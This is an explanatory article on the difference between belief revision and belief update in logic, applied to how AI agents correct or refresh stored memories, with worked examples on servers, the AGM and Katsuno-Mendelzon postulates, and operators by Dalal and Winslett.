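# Revision versus update: how an AI agent should change its stored beliefs when it was wrong and when the world has changed

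## Two ways a stored belief can fail: it was never true, or it stopped being true

Revision and update are two ways an agent changes its beliefs in response to new information. An agent *revises* its beliefs when the information shows that they were mistaken or incomplete about a world that has not changed, and *updates* them when the world they describe has changed. Database researchers and logicians worked out this distinction from the mid-1980s to 1992, and specialists still draw it the same way, as Aravanis and Koutras (2026) do in *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update*.

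Any AI agent that keeps a memory can have entries that fail in either way. If an entry was never true, the agent needs a correction. If it was true when the agent recorded it but has since stopped being true, the belief is stale, and the news that reveals this is a change report.

### What an agent's memory holds

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly observes a situation, picks an action and reads the result. The model's parameters don't change after training, so anything the agent learns while working must be stored outside them. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) defines agent memory as an external repository that connects the model's frozen knowledge with a changing environment. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) adds that this repository must outlast a single run of the model.

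*Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) describes the mainstream design for filling and using the repository. The system splits past conversation into windows by turn, session or topic. A language model with a fixed prompt extracts the key facts from each window and stores them as separate entries. When a question comes in, the system retrieves the most similar entries and gives them to the model along with the question. None of these steps checks whether an entry is still true.

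*Belief Memory* (2026) gives an example of such an entry. An agent calls a service, API X, gets repeated timeouts and stores the conclusion "API X failed". The service may only have been limiting the rate of requests for a while, but the entry doesn't record that possibility. The same text can therefore fail in either way. The diagnosis was wrong from the start if rate limiting caused the timeouts, whereas it was right but is now stale if the service really was down and its operators have since repaired it.

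In logic, a *belief base* is a finite list of the statements an agent actually stores, without their consequences. The *belief set* is much larger because it also includes every logical consequence of those statements. No real agent draws all these consequences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* acknowledges that the idealization is unrealistic. It also reports the philosopher Isaac Levi's interpretation of the belief set as what the agent is committed to believing, whether or not it has drawn the consequences.

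Both notions are needed, because two memories with the same belief set can change differently after the same news. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two people, Abe and Bob. Abe's base contains the beliefs that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Bob's base contains the same belief about the party and a rule that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. On these matters they believe exactly the same things, so questioning them would reveal no difference. Then both learn that the party will not support the subsidy. Abe still believes that Ms Smith will vote for it, while Bob concludes that she will not.

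The last notion is the *possible world*, one complete way things could be. An agent believes whatever is true in every world it has not ruled out, and has no settled opinion on anything that is true in some of those worlds and false in others. Possible worlds are useful for working out what an agent should believe in a small case. Listing them is not a practical way to build a memory, because their number doubles with every independent yes-or-no fact, and twenty such facts give more than a million worlds.

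### Two servers

An operations agent looks after two servers, A and B. It believes that exactly one of them holds live data, but doesn't know which. It has therefore ruled out two of the four possible worlds, the one where both servers hold live data and the one where neither does. It then receives the message "A holds live data".

Suppose nothing has happened to the servers, and the message comes from a colleague who has looked at A's disk. The agent then rules out the world in which only B holds live data. In the one remaining world, B holds no live data, so the agent may wipe B.

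Suppose instead that a deployment job has just loaded live data onto A. The agent still doesn't know which server held live data before the job ran, so it has to work out the job's effect in each possible case. If A already held the live data, A is still the only server that does. If B held it, both servers now hold live data. The agent can conclude that A holds live data, but it can't tell whether B does, so it should not wipe B.

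| Possible world | Before the message | After revision | After update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live data on A only | open | open | open |
| Live data on B only | open | ruled out | ruled out |
| Live data on both | ruled out | ruled out | open |
| Live data on neither | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |

The two operations give different results in the third row. There, revision only removes worlds, whereas update brings back one that the agent had correctly ruled out. The agent's beliefs implied "if A holds live data, B does not", even if no entry in its memory states this. Revision keeps that conditional and uses it to infer that B holds no live data. Update cannot rely on the conditional, because loading data onto A may have made it false.

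The message contradicts nothing the agent believed. A memory system that checks only whether new text contradicts old text would find no conflict on either reading, and would probably just add the new entry. The model would later retrieve "exactly one server holds live data" together with "A holds live data" and draw the inference that is safe only if nothing has changed.

The second reading assumes that loading data onto A leaves B unchanged. If the job had moved the data from B to A, B would hold none afterwards. A change's effect on the rest of the world depends on the kind of change, and the sentence "A holds live data" alone does not settle that either.

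The server example is a modern version of a case made standard by *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1992). An agent knows that either a book or a magazine is on a table, but not both. If somebody tells it that there is a book on the table, it should conclude that there is no magazine there. If somebody tells it that a person has since put a book on the table, it should not conclude this. *Relevance in Belief Update* (Aravanis, 2021) gives a variant in which a robot is ordered to make sure the book is on the floor. Revising by "the book is not on the table" yields the belief that the magazine is on the table. But the magazine may have been on the floor all along, and moving the book would not have put it on the table. An agent would make the same mistake if it took the loading of A as proof that B holds no live data.

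### Where the distinction comes from

The problem came up in databases before logicians took an interest in it. Winslett's Stanford thesis, *Updating Databases with Incomplete Information* (1987), starts from a table of employees in which Nilsson works in computer science and earns 40,000, while Reid earns 30,000 in a department that the database does not record. A user gives every computer scientist a ten per cent raise. Reid now earns 33,000 if Reid is a computer scientist and 30,000 if not, but an ordinary table cannot record that dependence. Winslett's solution defines an update by its effect on each possible state of the database separately, which is how the second reading of the server message works.

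Winslett came to the subject through a collaboration with Arthur Keller, publishing under the surname Wilkins. Their paper *On the Use of an Extended Relational Model to Handle Changing Incomplete Information* (Keller and Wilkins, 1985) already separates modelling worlds that are incompletely known from modelling changes in those worlds. *Is Belief Revision Harder Than You Thought?* (Winslett, 1986) also changes each alternative world separately, but calls this belief revision, where today we would call it update. Winslett objects to an earlier operation, TELL, because it could only eliminate possible states and never alter their contents. An agent that sees a robot arm lift block A off block B needs to alter the states it considers possible to record that A is no longer on B.

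Meanwhile, a theory of the other operation, revision, had grown out of work by Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson on changes in legal codes and by Peter Gärdenfors on the link between belief change and conditional sentences. Their joint 1985 paper presented the AGM model, named after their initials. It lays down *postulates*, conditions that every acceptable operation of a given kind must meet. For example, the agent must believe the new information after revising by it. The model takes a belief set and a sentence and returns a new belief set. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it has no explicit representation of time. The sentence "A holds live data" is therefore the same input whether a colleague has inspected the disk or a job has just written to it.

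Katsuno and Mendelzon therefore argued in 1992 that "no such set of postulates will be adequate for every application", because people modify a knowledge base for two different reasons. Their examples of update are a database command such as "increase Joe's salary by 5%" and the changes a robot makes through its own actions. They showed that the AGM postulates need drastic modification for these cases. In the same year they proposed one way to make the difference visible, by attaching a time to every sentence. In the server example, the agent believes that exactly one of the servers holds live data at time 1. The colleague's message adds that A holds live data at time 1, so B held none at that time. The deployment job adds that A holds live data at time 2, which implies nothing about B at time 1.

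Some theorists doubt that revision and update differ as much as this history suggests. *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (Bonanno, 2024) reconstructs both from conditionals that an agent already believes, of the form "if this were so, that would be so". The two operations then differ only in two formal properties, which revision has in a stronger form than update. Bonanno concludes that it is questionable to describe either operation as a response to new information.

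His own example nevertheless shows why a designer cannot treat revision and update as interchangeable. An agent outside two closed rooms believes that the lights are either on in both or off in both. If it is certain that nobody has gone in, and a camera shows the light on in room B, it must conclude that the light is on in room A too. If it instead watches a robot enter room B, where a motion sensor switches on the light, it learns nothing about room A. The right conclusion depends on how the light came to be on, which the sentence "the light in room B is on" doesn't specify, even though the two cases may share most of their mathematics.

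### "Update" in memory products

Documentation for memory software uses the word "update" differently. Mem0's *Update Memory Operation*, a manual page for a memory layer for agents, recommends the `update` call both when a user changes a preference and when a user clarifies a fact. The call overwrites the stored text. If the new text is "Alex now prefers decaf coffee", the word "now" is the only sign in the entry that Alex's taste has changed, and a developer who wants to keep the reason for the write has to put it in the optional metadata. Lyzr's *Update Memories* also describes an `update` method that corrects a fact, refines a preference or reflects a change in the user's circumstances.

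Researchers are no more consistent. The survey *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) uses "updating" for modifying entries both to keep them accurate and to reflect the latest knowledge. In *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2026) use both words, but they draw the distinction differently from logicians. For them, an update adds an observation or merges it into a record, and a revision replaces a record that has become inconsistent or outdated, so a server whose contents have changed calls for revision. They also note that a system has to determine whether an apparent conflict comes from a genuine change, an unreliable observation or information that holds only at another time or in another situation.

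A few designs make part of this distinction under other names. *Memory-R2* (2026) uses a memory manager, a model that decides what to do with each new fact. Its prompt allows the manager to delete an entry only if the new fact proves the entry false or invalid, "not merely outdated". The rule is sensible, but the manager must still work out whether an entry is false or outdated. Below, "update" always has the logicians' sense, and "write" means a change to the stored text.

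The agent with the two servers has to work in a definite order. First it identifies which kind of report it has received, which may take more than the wording of the message. Then it applies the matching operation, revision or update, and records the result so that a later reader can tell whether the old entry was a mistake or had become outdated. Next it works out what the change means for other entries, such as a backup plan that assumed B held no live data. Only then does it decide whether it knows enough to wipe B.

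## How to correct a belief that was never true

An agent should revise its beliefs when it receives new information about a world that hasn't changed, such as a colleague's report after inspecting a server's disk. Konieczny's *Dynamics of Beliefs* derives the theory of revision from three demands: the agent accepts the new information, ends up with consistent beliefs, and changes its old beliefs as little as possible. The theory's postulates turn these demands into conditions that a designer can use to check a revision operation.

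### The six postulates

In 1991 Katsuno and Mendelzon restated the AGM postulates for a language with finitely many basic yes-or-no facts, where one sentence, ψ, can sum up everything the agent believes. The news is another sentence, μ, and ψ ∘ μ sums up what the agent believes after revising ψ by μ. In the table, φ is any further piece of news, ∧ means "and", and ≡ means "is logically equivalent to".

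| | In symbols | In words | AGM postulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | ψ ∘ μ implies μ | The agent believes the news. | Success |
| R2 | If ψ ∧ μ is consistent, then ψ ∘ μ ≡ ψ ∧ μ | If the news fits the old beliefs, the agent simply adds it. | Inclusion and Vacuity |
| R3 | If μ is consistent, so is ψ ∘ μ | Consistent news never leaves the agent with contradictory beliefs. | Consistency |
| R4 | If ψ₁ ≡ ψ₂ and μ₁ ≡ μ₂, then ψ₁ ∘ μ₁ ≡ ψ₂ ∘ μ₂ | Wording makes no difference. | Extensionality, in a stronger form |
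| R5 | (ψ ∘ μ) ∧ φ implies ψ ∘ (μ ∧ φ) | Hearing μ and φ together yields no belief beyond those the agent gets by revising by μ and then adding φ. | Superexpansion |
| R6 | If (ψ ∘ μ) ∧ φ is consistent, then ψ ∘ (μ ∧ φ) implies (ψ ∘ μ) ∧ φ | If φ fits the result of revising by μ, hearing both together yields all of those beliefs. | Subexpansion |

Of the eight AGM postulates, only Closure, which requires the new belief set to contain all its own consequences, has no counterpart here. Katsuno and Mendelzon could leave it out because they represent beliefs as a single sentence, which already implies its consequences.

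R4 is stronger than the original AGM postulate, extensionality, which requires only that a given belief set change in the same way in response to equivalent pieces of news. R4 also requires two agents with equivalent beliefs to change them in the same way. Abe and Bob violate this requirement because they agreed about the steel subsidy and then drew opposite conclusions about Ms Smith. Jin and Thielscher (2006), in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, call the extra requirement highly controversial and return to the weaker condition.

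### When the news fits: preservation

R2 applies when the news is consistent with what the agent already believes. The agent must then keep all its old beliefs, a requirement called preservation. It may add only the news and what follows from the news and the old beliefs together.

R2 let the agent with two servers combine "A holds live data" with "exactly one server holds live data" and conclude that it could wipe B. A memory system that overwrote "exactly one server holds live data" with "A holds live data", because the two texts look alike, would break R2, and the agent would no longer know that B is safe to wipe. A system makes the same mistake when it replaces "Alex drinks coffee" with "Alex drinks tea", since Alex may well drink both.

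Preservation can cause harm, however, if the belief that exactly one server holds live data was a mistake. The agent will then wipe live data from B while satisfying all six postulates. Some theorists therefore study operations that do not require preservation. Booth and Varzinczak (2026), in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, describe agents that believe "if p then q", learn that q is false, and still do not conclude that p is false. The inference these agents do not make is the same kind as the one from "A holds live data" to "B holds none". Booth and Varzinczak also give an extra condition that restores preservation for designers who want it.

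### Keeping the closest worlds

The postulates constrain the result of a revision but don't specify how to compute it. Katsuno and Mendelzon supplied a method with a representation theorem, a proof that the operations satisfying the postulates are exactly those the method can produce.

The construction starts by ranking all possible worlds by their distance from the agent's beliefs taken as a whole. Any two worlds must be comparable, though they may tie. The worlds that the agent has not ruled out tie for closest, and every other world lies strictly further away. Equivalent bodies of belief must also receive the same ranking. To revise by μ, the agent keeps the closest worlds in which μ is true:

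Mod(ψ ∘ μ) = min(Mod(μ), ≤ψ)

Here Mod(μ) is the set of worlds in which μ is true, and ≤ψ is the ranking. By the theorem, an operation satisfies R1 to R6 exactly when some ranking of this kind produces it.

Such a ranking satisfies the postulates. The agent keeps only worlds in which μ is true, so R1 holds. If μ is true in any worlds the agent had not ruled out, exactly those worlds are the closest μ-worlds, as R2 requires. R3 holds because a finite, non-empty set of worlds always has a closest member, and R4 holds because equivalent sentences are true in the same worlds. For R5 and R6, suppose that φ is true in some of the closest μ-worlds. No other world in which both μ and φ are true is closer, so the agent keeps the closest μ-worlds where φ is true when it learns both sentences at once.

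Conversely, we can recover the ranking from a revision operation. If revising by "the actual world is either w or v" leaves only one of the two worlds, that world is the closer one, and if both remain, they tie.

The phrase "taken as a whole" matters, because update measures closeness separately from each world the agent considers possible.

Many rankings meet these conditions, so the postulates don't determine what the agent should believe after a conflict, as Aravanis (2025) notes in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*. At one extreme, *full-meet revision* puts all the ruled-out worlds at the same distance. When news contradicts its beliefs, the agent then keeps every world in which the news is true, so it believes the news and its consequences and forgets everything else. The philosopher Hans Rott calls this "amnesic" revision. It satisfies all six postulates,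 and Jin and Thielscher conclude that the postulates are too weak to capture minimal change. An auditor who learns only that a memory system "satisfies AGM" therefore can't tell how much of its memory the system will keep the first time news contradicts its beliefs.

### Dalal's operator: counting the facts that differ

Dalal (1988), in *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision*, proposed a ranking that retains more. The distance between two worlds is the number of basic facts on which they differ. The distance of a world from the agent's beliefs is its distance from the nearest world the agent has not ruled out:

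D(ψ, w) = the smallest number of facts on which w differs from any world in Mod(ψ)

In the two-server case, the worlds "A only" and "B only" are at distance 0, and "both" and "neither" are at distance 1. The news that A holds live data is true in "A only" and in "both". The agent keeps the closer of the two, "A only", as before.

The ranking matters more when the news rules out every situation the agent thought possible. Suppose the agent had stored the belief that both servers hold live data, and an engineer who has checked the disks reports only that at least one server doesn't.

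| Possible world | Distance from the old belief | Is the report true there? | Dalal's operator | Full-meet revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live data on both | 0 | no | ruled out | ruled out |
| Live data on A only | 1 | yes | open | open |
| Live data on B only | 1 | yes | open | open |
| Live data on neither | 2 | yes | ruled out | open |

With Dalal's operator, the agent concludes that exactly one server holds live data. With full-meet revision, it must also allow that neither server does. If its memory had contained an unrelated fact, such as that a third server makes nightly backups, full-meet revision would have removed that too.

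This is Dalal's example with servers in place of letters. Dalal compares the result with those of four earlier methods, including Winslett's, and all four return only the report. Two of them would match Dalal's answer if the memory stored "A holds live data" and "B holds live data" as separate entries, but not if it stored them as one entry joined by "and". Dalal thought it counterintuitive that such a small difference in wording should matter.

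Dalal also shows how to compute the result without listing worlds. The agent starts with the sentence that sums up its old beliefs. For each basic fact in the sentence, it makes one copy with that fact replaced by "true" and another with it replaced by "false". It then joins all the copies with "or". The new sentence allows for an error in any single fact. If it is consistent with the news, the agent adds the news and stops. If not, the agent repeats the procedure on the new sentence, which allows for one more error each time.

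Each round needs a consistency check, which is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, report similar worst-case results for AGM revision in general and conclude that exact implementation is infeasible for large applications.

A weakness of counting is that it treats every fact as equally likely to be wrong. Dalal discusses a faulty device in which either component b has failed or c, d and e all have. Dalal's operator returns only the single-fault diagnosis, while a method by the computer scientist Raymond Reiter returns both. If c, d and e share a power supply, one failure could explain all three, so the single-fault diagnosis would not necessarily be more likely.

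A designer can rank beliefs by their value in inquiry instead of by a count. Gärdenfors proposed this ordering and called it *epistemic entrenchment*. An agent using it would give up a single observation before a law of nature. But somebody has to supply the ordering, and Almeida and Casals find little guidance in the theory on how to obtain one from users, data or experts.

### Giving up a belief without replacing it

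Some corrections remove a belief without replacing it. Suppose an agent stored "API X failed" because its requests timed out, and an engineer points out that the timeouts don't show whether the service failed or was only limiting requests. The agent should stop believing that the service failed, without concluding that it didn't. This operation is called contraction, written K ÷ p for a belief set K and an unwanted belief p.

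To give up a belief p (contraction), the agent keeps all the worlds it considered possible and adds the closest ones in which p is false. *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) defines contraction using sentences instead of worlds. Its method, *partial meet contraction*, finds the largest parts of the belief set that do not imply p, selects the best of them and keeps only the beliefs that the selected parts share.

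The *Levi identity*, named after Isaac Levi, defines revision in terms of contraction. To revise by μ, first give up the negation of μ, then add μ:

K * μ = (K ÷ ¬μ) + μ

The star stands for revision, ¬ for "not", and the plus sign for adding a sentence together with everything that now follows. The agent believed that both servers hold live data. According to the report, they don't both hold it, so the agent first gives up that belief. With Dalal's distances, this makes "A only" and "B only" possible again, while "both" remains possible. Adding the report then rules out "both", which gives the same result as in the table. One can also define contraction from revision, and Dalal observes that his operator never uses contraction.

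A contraction shouldn't remove more beliefs than it has to. The AGM model enforces this with the *recovery* postulate, which requires that if the agent gives up p and then adds p again, all its original beliefs return.

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

Recovery holds for the worlds construction because contraction only brings back worlds where p is false, and adding p again removes them all. It also seems right in simple cases. If someone stops believing there is a dollar in her pocket and then believes it again, she has the same beliefs she started with.

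The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to Recovery, the principle that removing a belief and then adding it back restores all the original beliefs. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then reveals that the book is a novel, so the reader gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child. Later a reliable source confirms that she did have a child. Recovery then requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for that was the novel.

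The contraction brought back only worlds in which Cleopatra was childless, so the reader still believes the unstated conditional "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter". On learning from the reliable source that she had a child, the reader again concludes that she had a son and a daughter. An agent that had discarded a fabricated incident report could restore its details in the same way once a trustworthy log confirmed that some incident had occurred.

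Avoiding recovery within belief sets has proved difficult. *Core-retainment*, which lets the agent give up a belief only if that belief helps to imply p, looks weaker than recovery but entails it on belief sets. Rott and Maurice Pagnucco developed an alternative, *severe withdrawal*, that avoids recovery but makes unrelated beliefs interfere with each other. If someone believes that her car is outside the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, then for at least one of these beliefs, giving it up means losing the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still lists a plausible contraction of belief sets without recovery as an open problem.

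### Stored memories are belief bases

An agent avoids the Cleopatra problem if it works only on the entries it stores. Suppose these include "Cleopatra had a son" and "Cleopatra had a daughter". To stop believing that she had a child, the agent deletes both, because each implies that she did. When a reliable source later confirms that she had a child, the agent adds only that. It doesn't conclude that she had a son, because the conditional "if she had a child, she had a son" followed only from the deleted entries.

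A real agent has to work with its finite list of entries, which means giving up R4, as the example of Abe and Bob showed.

Without recovery, another condition must prevent needless deletion. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's *relevance* condition does this for bases. Suppose the agent contracts a base by p and deletes an entry q. Relevance requires some set of old entries that includes everything that survived, does not imply p, and would imply p if q were added. For a base, core-retainment drops the requirement that the set include everything that survived, so q only has to belong to some minimal group of old entries that implies p.

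Suppose a memory holds these four entries:

- A holds live data.
- Exactly one of A and B holds live data.
- If A holds live data, B is a blank spare.
- Server C makes nightly backups.

An administrator warns the agent that it has no good reason to believe that B is free of live data. The first entry, combined with either the second or the third, implies this belief, so the agent has to give up either the first entry or both of the others.

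| Entries deleted | Relevance | Core-retainment |
|---|---|---|
| "A holds live data" | met | met |
| "Exactly one" and "blank spare" | met | met |
| "A holds live data", "exactly one" and "blank spare" | met | met |
| "A holds live data" and "exactly one" | broken | met |
| "A holds live data" and "nightly backups" | broken | broken |

Both conditions protect the note about backups, which was unrelated. Only relevance rules out the fourth row, where the agent also deletes "exactly one" although deleting "A holds live data" had already solved the problem. Deleting all three entries is acceptable because an agent with no reason to prefer either of the first two repairs can cautiously keep only the entries that both would keep. Neither condition determines which repair is right, since that again depends on which entries the agent has better reason to trust.

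Developers have begun to apply these ideas to agent memory. Park (2026), in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, presents Kumiho, a memory that stores versioned entries in a graph and uses a formal belief-revision semantics for changes to them. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026) cites Kumiho as evidence that AGM guarantees are feasible in an agent's memory. According to that paper, relevance ensures minimal change and core-retainment prevents unjustified deletion. For a finite store of entries, these two conditions are more informative than the general AGM label, because full-meet revision also qualifies for that label.

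Belief bases also let a designer choose when to remove a conflict. *Internal revision* follows the Levi identity and removes the conflict before adding the new information. *External revision* adds the new information first and then removes the conflict. External revision is impossible with belief sets, because a contradictory belief set contains every sentence and no longer shows what the agent used to believe. A memory that appends new entries immediately and resolves conflicts later uses external revision. Until the conflicts are resolved, a search may return the old entry, the new one or both.

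Correcting the list of stored beliefs may still not be enough. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that an agent's beliefs may be spread over its explicit memory, retrieved context, accumulated summaries and the model's parameters. In the theory, a belief that only follows from other entries disappears when those entries are removed. But a summary that the system saved as a separate entry stays, so "B is empty, see notes" can remain in memory after the notes are deleted.

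### Refusing a report

Success (R1) is the most disputed of the basic AGM postulates. An agent that satisfies it accepts every report, which Dalal describes as "a complete reliance on the truth of the new information". If the agent stores what it reads in messages, web pages and the output of other programs, the most recent text always overrides any earlier belief that conflicts with it.

R1 can be defended on the grounds that it was never meant for such inputs. Jin and Thielscher say the AGM model assumes that new information describes a static world and is more reliable than the agent's prior beliefs. When the new information is not more reliable, Konieczny advises either *non-prioritized revision*, which does not automatically give it precedence, or an operation that merges several sources of equal standing.

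James Delgrande, Didier Dubois and Jérôme Lang argue, as Konieczny reports, that if a series of reports describes the same unchanging world, there is no reason to prefer the latest. An engineer's inspection on Monday is better evidence about a disk than a guess on Tuesday. They propose weighting reports by reliability, regardless of the order in which they arrive. Recency does matter when the world may have changed between reports, so an agent that always prefers the newest entry in its memory is treating every conflict as a change in the world.

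Non-prioritized revision takes several forms. In *credibility-limited revision*, the designer specifies a set of credible sentences. The agent revises its beliefs as usual when a report is in the set and ignores any other report. Makinson's *screened revision* instead protects some core beliefs, such as an inventory that the administrators have signed, and the agent rejects whatever contradicts them. In *semi-revision* of a belief base, the agent adds the report and then restores consistency by dropping either the report or some of the old entries. *Selective revision* lets the agent accept part of a report, such as that A holds live data but not that B has been empty since March.

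Credibility-limited revision should include AGM revision, which always accepts new information, as the special case in which every report is credible. Sauerwald (2024), in *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces*, found that when the theory allows inconsistent beliefs and inputs, the credibility-limited operators include none of the AGM operators. Sauerwald's extended definition includes them all.

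Simply accepting or rejecting a report may also be too crude, because an incredible report can become credible once somebody explains it. Booth and Varzinczak give the example "My five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today". A sensible listener holds off on believing this, then accepts it after learning that the King visited a local school.

They model this by giving each world a lower and an upper rank. The agent keeps a world if its lower rank is no higher than the lowest upper rank among the worlds in which the report is true. One of their numerical examples fits the lunch. The world with both a lunch and a school visit has lower rank 2 and upper rank 3, while the world with a lunch but no visit has lower rank 3 and upper rank 1. If the report mentions only the lunch, the lowest upper rank is 1. Both worlds have lower ranks above 1, so the agent rejects the report. If the report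 mentions both the lunch and the visit, it is true only in the first world. That world's lower rank of 2 is below its upper rank of 3, so the agent accepts the report.

The longer report is thus credible although the shorter one, which follows from it, is not. Earlier versions of credibility-limited revision ruled this out by requiring every consequence of a credible sentence to be credible too. The example is a reason for a memory system to store refused reports outside the agent's beliefs, so that the agent can reconsider them if an explanation arrives later.

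Refusing new information can also protect a false belief. If the signed inventory is wrong, screened revision will reject every accurate correction that contradicts it. Under this logic, the designer decides what counts as credible. *Closing the Feedback Loop* proposes learning this by checking stored knowledge against what happens when the agent relies on it.

A report's credibility also depends on whether the agent takes it as a correction or as news of a change. If an engineer found live data on A's disk yesterday, "A holds no live data" is hard to believe as a correction, but easy to believe as news of a change if a migration job ran overnight.

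## How to bring beliefs up to date when the world has changed

When a deployment job has loaded live data onto server A, an agent updates its beliefs by taking each world it considered possible, working out what that world has become, and keeping all the results. Revision instead keeps only the worlds that fit the new information and are closest to the agent's beliefs as a whole, so some of the worlds it started with may contribute nothing to the result.

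### The eight postulates

Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed eight postulates for update in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*. Creignou, Haret and colleagues still build on them in *Representation Results for Belief Update in Closed Fragments of Propositional Logic* (2026). In the table, ψ ⋄ μ stands for what the agent believes after updating ψ by μ, and ∨ means "or". The other symbols mean the same as in R1 to R6.

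| | In symbols | In words | Compared with revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | ψ ⋄ μ implies μ | The agent believes the news. | Same as R1 |
| U2 | If ψ implies μ, then ψ ⋄ μ ≡ ψ | News that the agent already believes changes nothing. | Weaker than R2, if ψ is consistent |
| U3 | If ψ is consistent and μ is consistent, so is ψ ⋄ μ | Consistent beliefs stay consistent after consistent news. | Weaker than R3 |
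| U4 | If ψ₁ ≡ ψ₂ and μ₁ ≡ μ₂, then ψ₁ ⋄ μ₁ ≡ ψ₂ ⋄ μ₂ | Wording makes no difference. | Same as R4 |
| U5 | (ψ ⋄ μ) ∧ φ implies ψ ⋄ (μ ∧ φ) | Hearing μ and φ together yields no belief beyond those the agent gets by updating by μ and then adding φ. | Same as R5 |
| U6 | If ψ ⋄ μ implies φ and ψ ⋄ φ implies μ, then ψ ⋄ μ ≡ ψ ⋄ φ | If each of two reports would make the agent believe the other, they have the same effect. | Also true of revision |
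| U7 | If ψ leaves only one world open, then (ψ ⋄ μ) ∧ (ψ ⋄ φ) implies ψ ⋄ (μ ∨ φ) | For an agent sure of everything, a world that is open after μ and also after φ is open after "μ or φ". | Also true of revision |
| U8 | (ψ₁ ∨ ψ₂) ⋄ μ ≡ (ψ₁ ⋄ μ) ∨ (ψ₂ ⋄ μ) | The agent changes each possibility separately and pools the results. | No counterpart |

Suppose the agent has ruled out all but two worlds, described by ψ₁ and ψ₂. Under U8, the agent updates ψ₁ by the news as if it were certain of ψ₁, does the same with ψ₂, and joins the two results with "or". The agent can split its beliefs this way however many worlds are open, until it has only single worlds to update.

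Each of those worlds has at least one successor by U3, so the agent never learns anything from an update about how things were before the change. It can still learn about the past from other reports. If it learns from a log that A already held the live data before the job ran, it first revises by that fact, which leaves "A only" as the one possibility, and then updates, after which it may wipe B.

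### A ranking around every world

Katsuno and Mendelzon's representation theorem for update gives every world w a ranking of its own, ≤w, in which w comes strictly first. To update by μ, the agent finds the closest μ-worlds to each world it considers possible, and collects them:

Mod(ψ ⋄ μ) = the union, over every w in Mod(ψ), of min(Mod(μ), ≤w)

An operation satisfies U1 to U8 exactly when some family of rankings produces it in this way. Unlike the rankings for revision, these rankings may leave two worlds incomparable. A ninth postulate, U9, applies R6 to agents that consider only one world possible. If an operation also satisfies U9, it comes from rankings in which any two worlds are comparable.

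The best-known family of rankings comes from Winslett's *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach* (1988), which treats the difference between two worlds as the set of facts on which they disagree. Starting from w, the agent rejects a μ-world if another μ-world differs from w on only some of the facts on which the first one does, and on no others. Kenneth Forbus's operator instead counts the facts on which the worlds disagree, as Dalal's does for revision. *Belief Update in the Horn Fragment*, by Creignou, Haret and colleagues, reports that Forbus's operator satisfies all nine postulates and Winslett's satisfies the first eight.

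For the two servers, both operators give the same answer.

| Before the job | Possible outcome | Facts that change | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | A only | none | yes |
| A only | both | B | no |
| B only | A only | A and B | no |
| B only | both | A | yes |

"A only" stays as it is and "B only" becomes "both", so the agent must not wipe B.

This violates preservation, because the agent gives up "exactly one server holds live data" even though the news was consistent with it. U2 requires the agent to keep its old beliefs only if it already believed the news, and here it did not.

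Update is also more cautious than revision whenever the news is consistent with the old beliefs. Updating on a trivial truth leaves ψ unchanged by U2, so in that case U5 reduces to the statement that ψ ∧ φ implies ψ ⋄ φ, which Bonanno proves as a lemma. This means that every world the agent considered possible and in which the news is true stays possible. An agent that updates when it should have revised therefore draws no unwarranted conclusion in such cases. It only learns less than it could have and so, for example, keeps a server it could safely have wiped.

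Caution can also mean giving up a belief that new information does not contradict. In an example by Creignou and colleagues, a smart-home assistant has instructions to keep the temperature above 15 degrees and the Wi-Fi off after 9 p.m. It then notices that the user turns the Wi-Fi on when the family is online, and adopts the rule "Wi-Fi on if and only if the family is online". Revision would keep "Wi-Fi off" and conclude that the family is offline. Winslett's operator leaves the world where the family is offline unchanged, because it already fits the rule. The world where the family is online can change in two minimal ways, by turning on the Wi-Fi or by taking the family offline. When the resulting worlds are pooled, the assistant keeps the temperature setting and the new rule but drops "Wi-Fi off". The example assumes that the rule reflects a change in what the user wants.

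If the news concerns a single fact, and no general law ties that fact to others, the agent can apply Winslett's method without listing worlds. It makes two copies of the sentence that sums up its beliefs, replaces the fact with "true" in one copy and "false" in the other, joins the copies with "or", and adds the news. For example, if the agent believes that exactly one of two servers, A and B, holds live data, and the news is about A, the first copy becomes "B holds none" and the second becomes "B holds some". One of these must be true, so joining them with "or" adds no information, and only the news remains. Dalal's procedure for revision makes similar copies, but only needs them when the news contradicts the old beliefs.

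### Changing the world, or only its description

Winslett designed the possible models approach in response to Matthew Ginsberg and David Smith's method, which keeps as many stored sentences as it can without contradicting the new information, then adds that information. A memory system that deletes an entry only when new text contradicts it works in much the same way, and Winslett's objection to their method applies to it too.

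In Winslett's example, Aunt Agatha is in the kitchen while her robot, Tyro, moves things around the living room. She asks Tyro to put the television on one of two ventilation ducts, and the record now includes "the television is on duct 1 or duct 2". Next she asks for it on duct 1. The older sentence is consistent with that, so it stays. Finally she asks Tyro to take the television off duct 1. The method removes "the television is on duct 1", but again keeps the older sentence because the new information doesn't contradict it. Together with "the television is not on duct 1", the older sentence implies that the television is on duct 2. But Tyro may have put it on the floor. The older sentence was true before the last move, but is no longer reliable.

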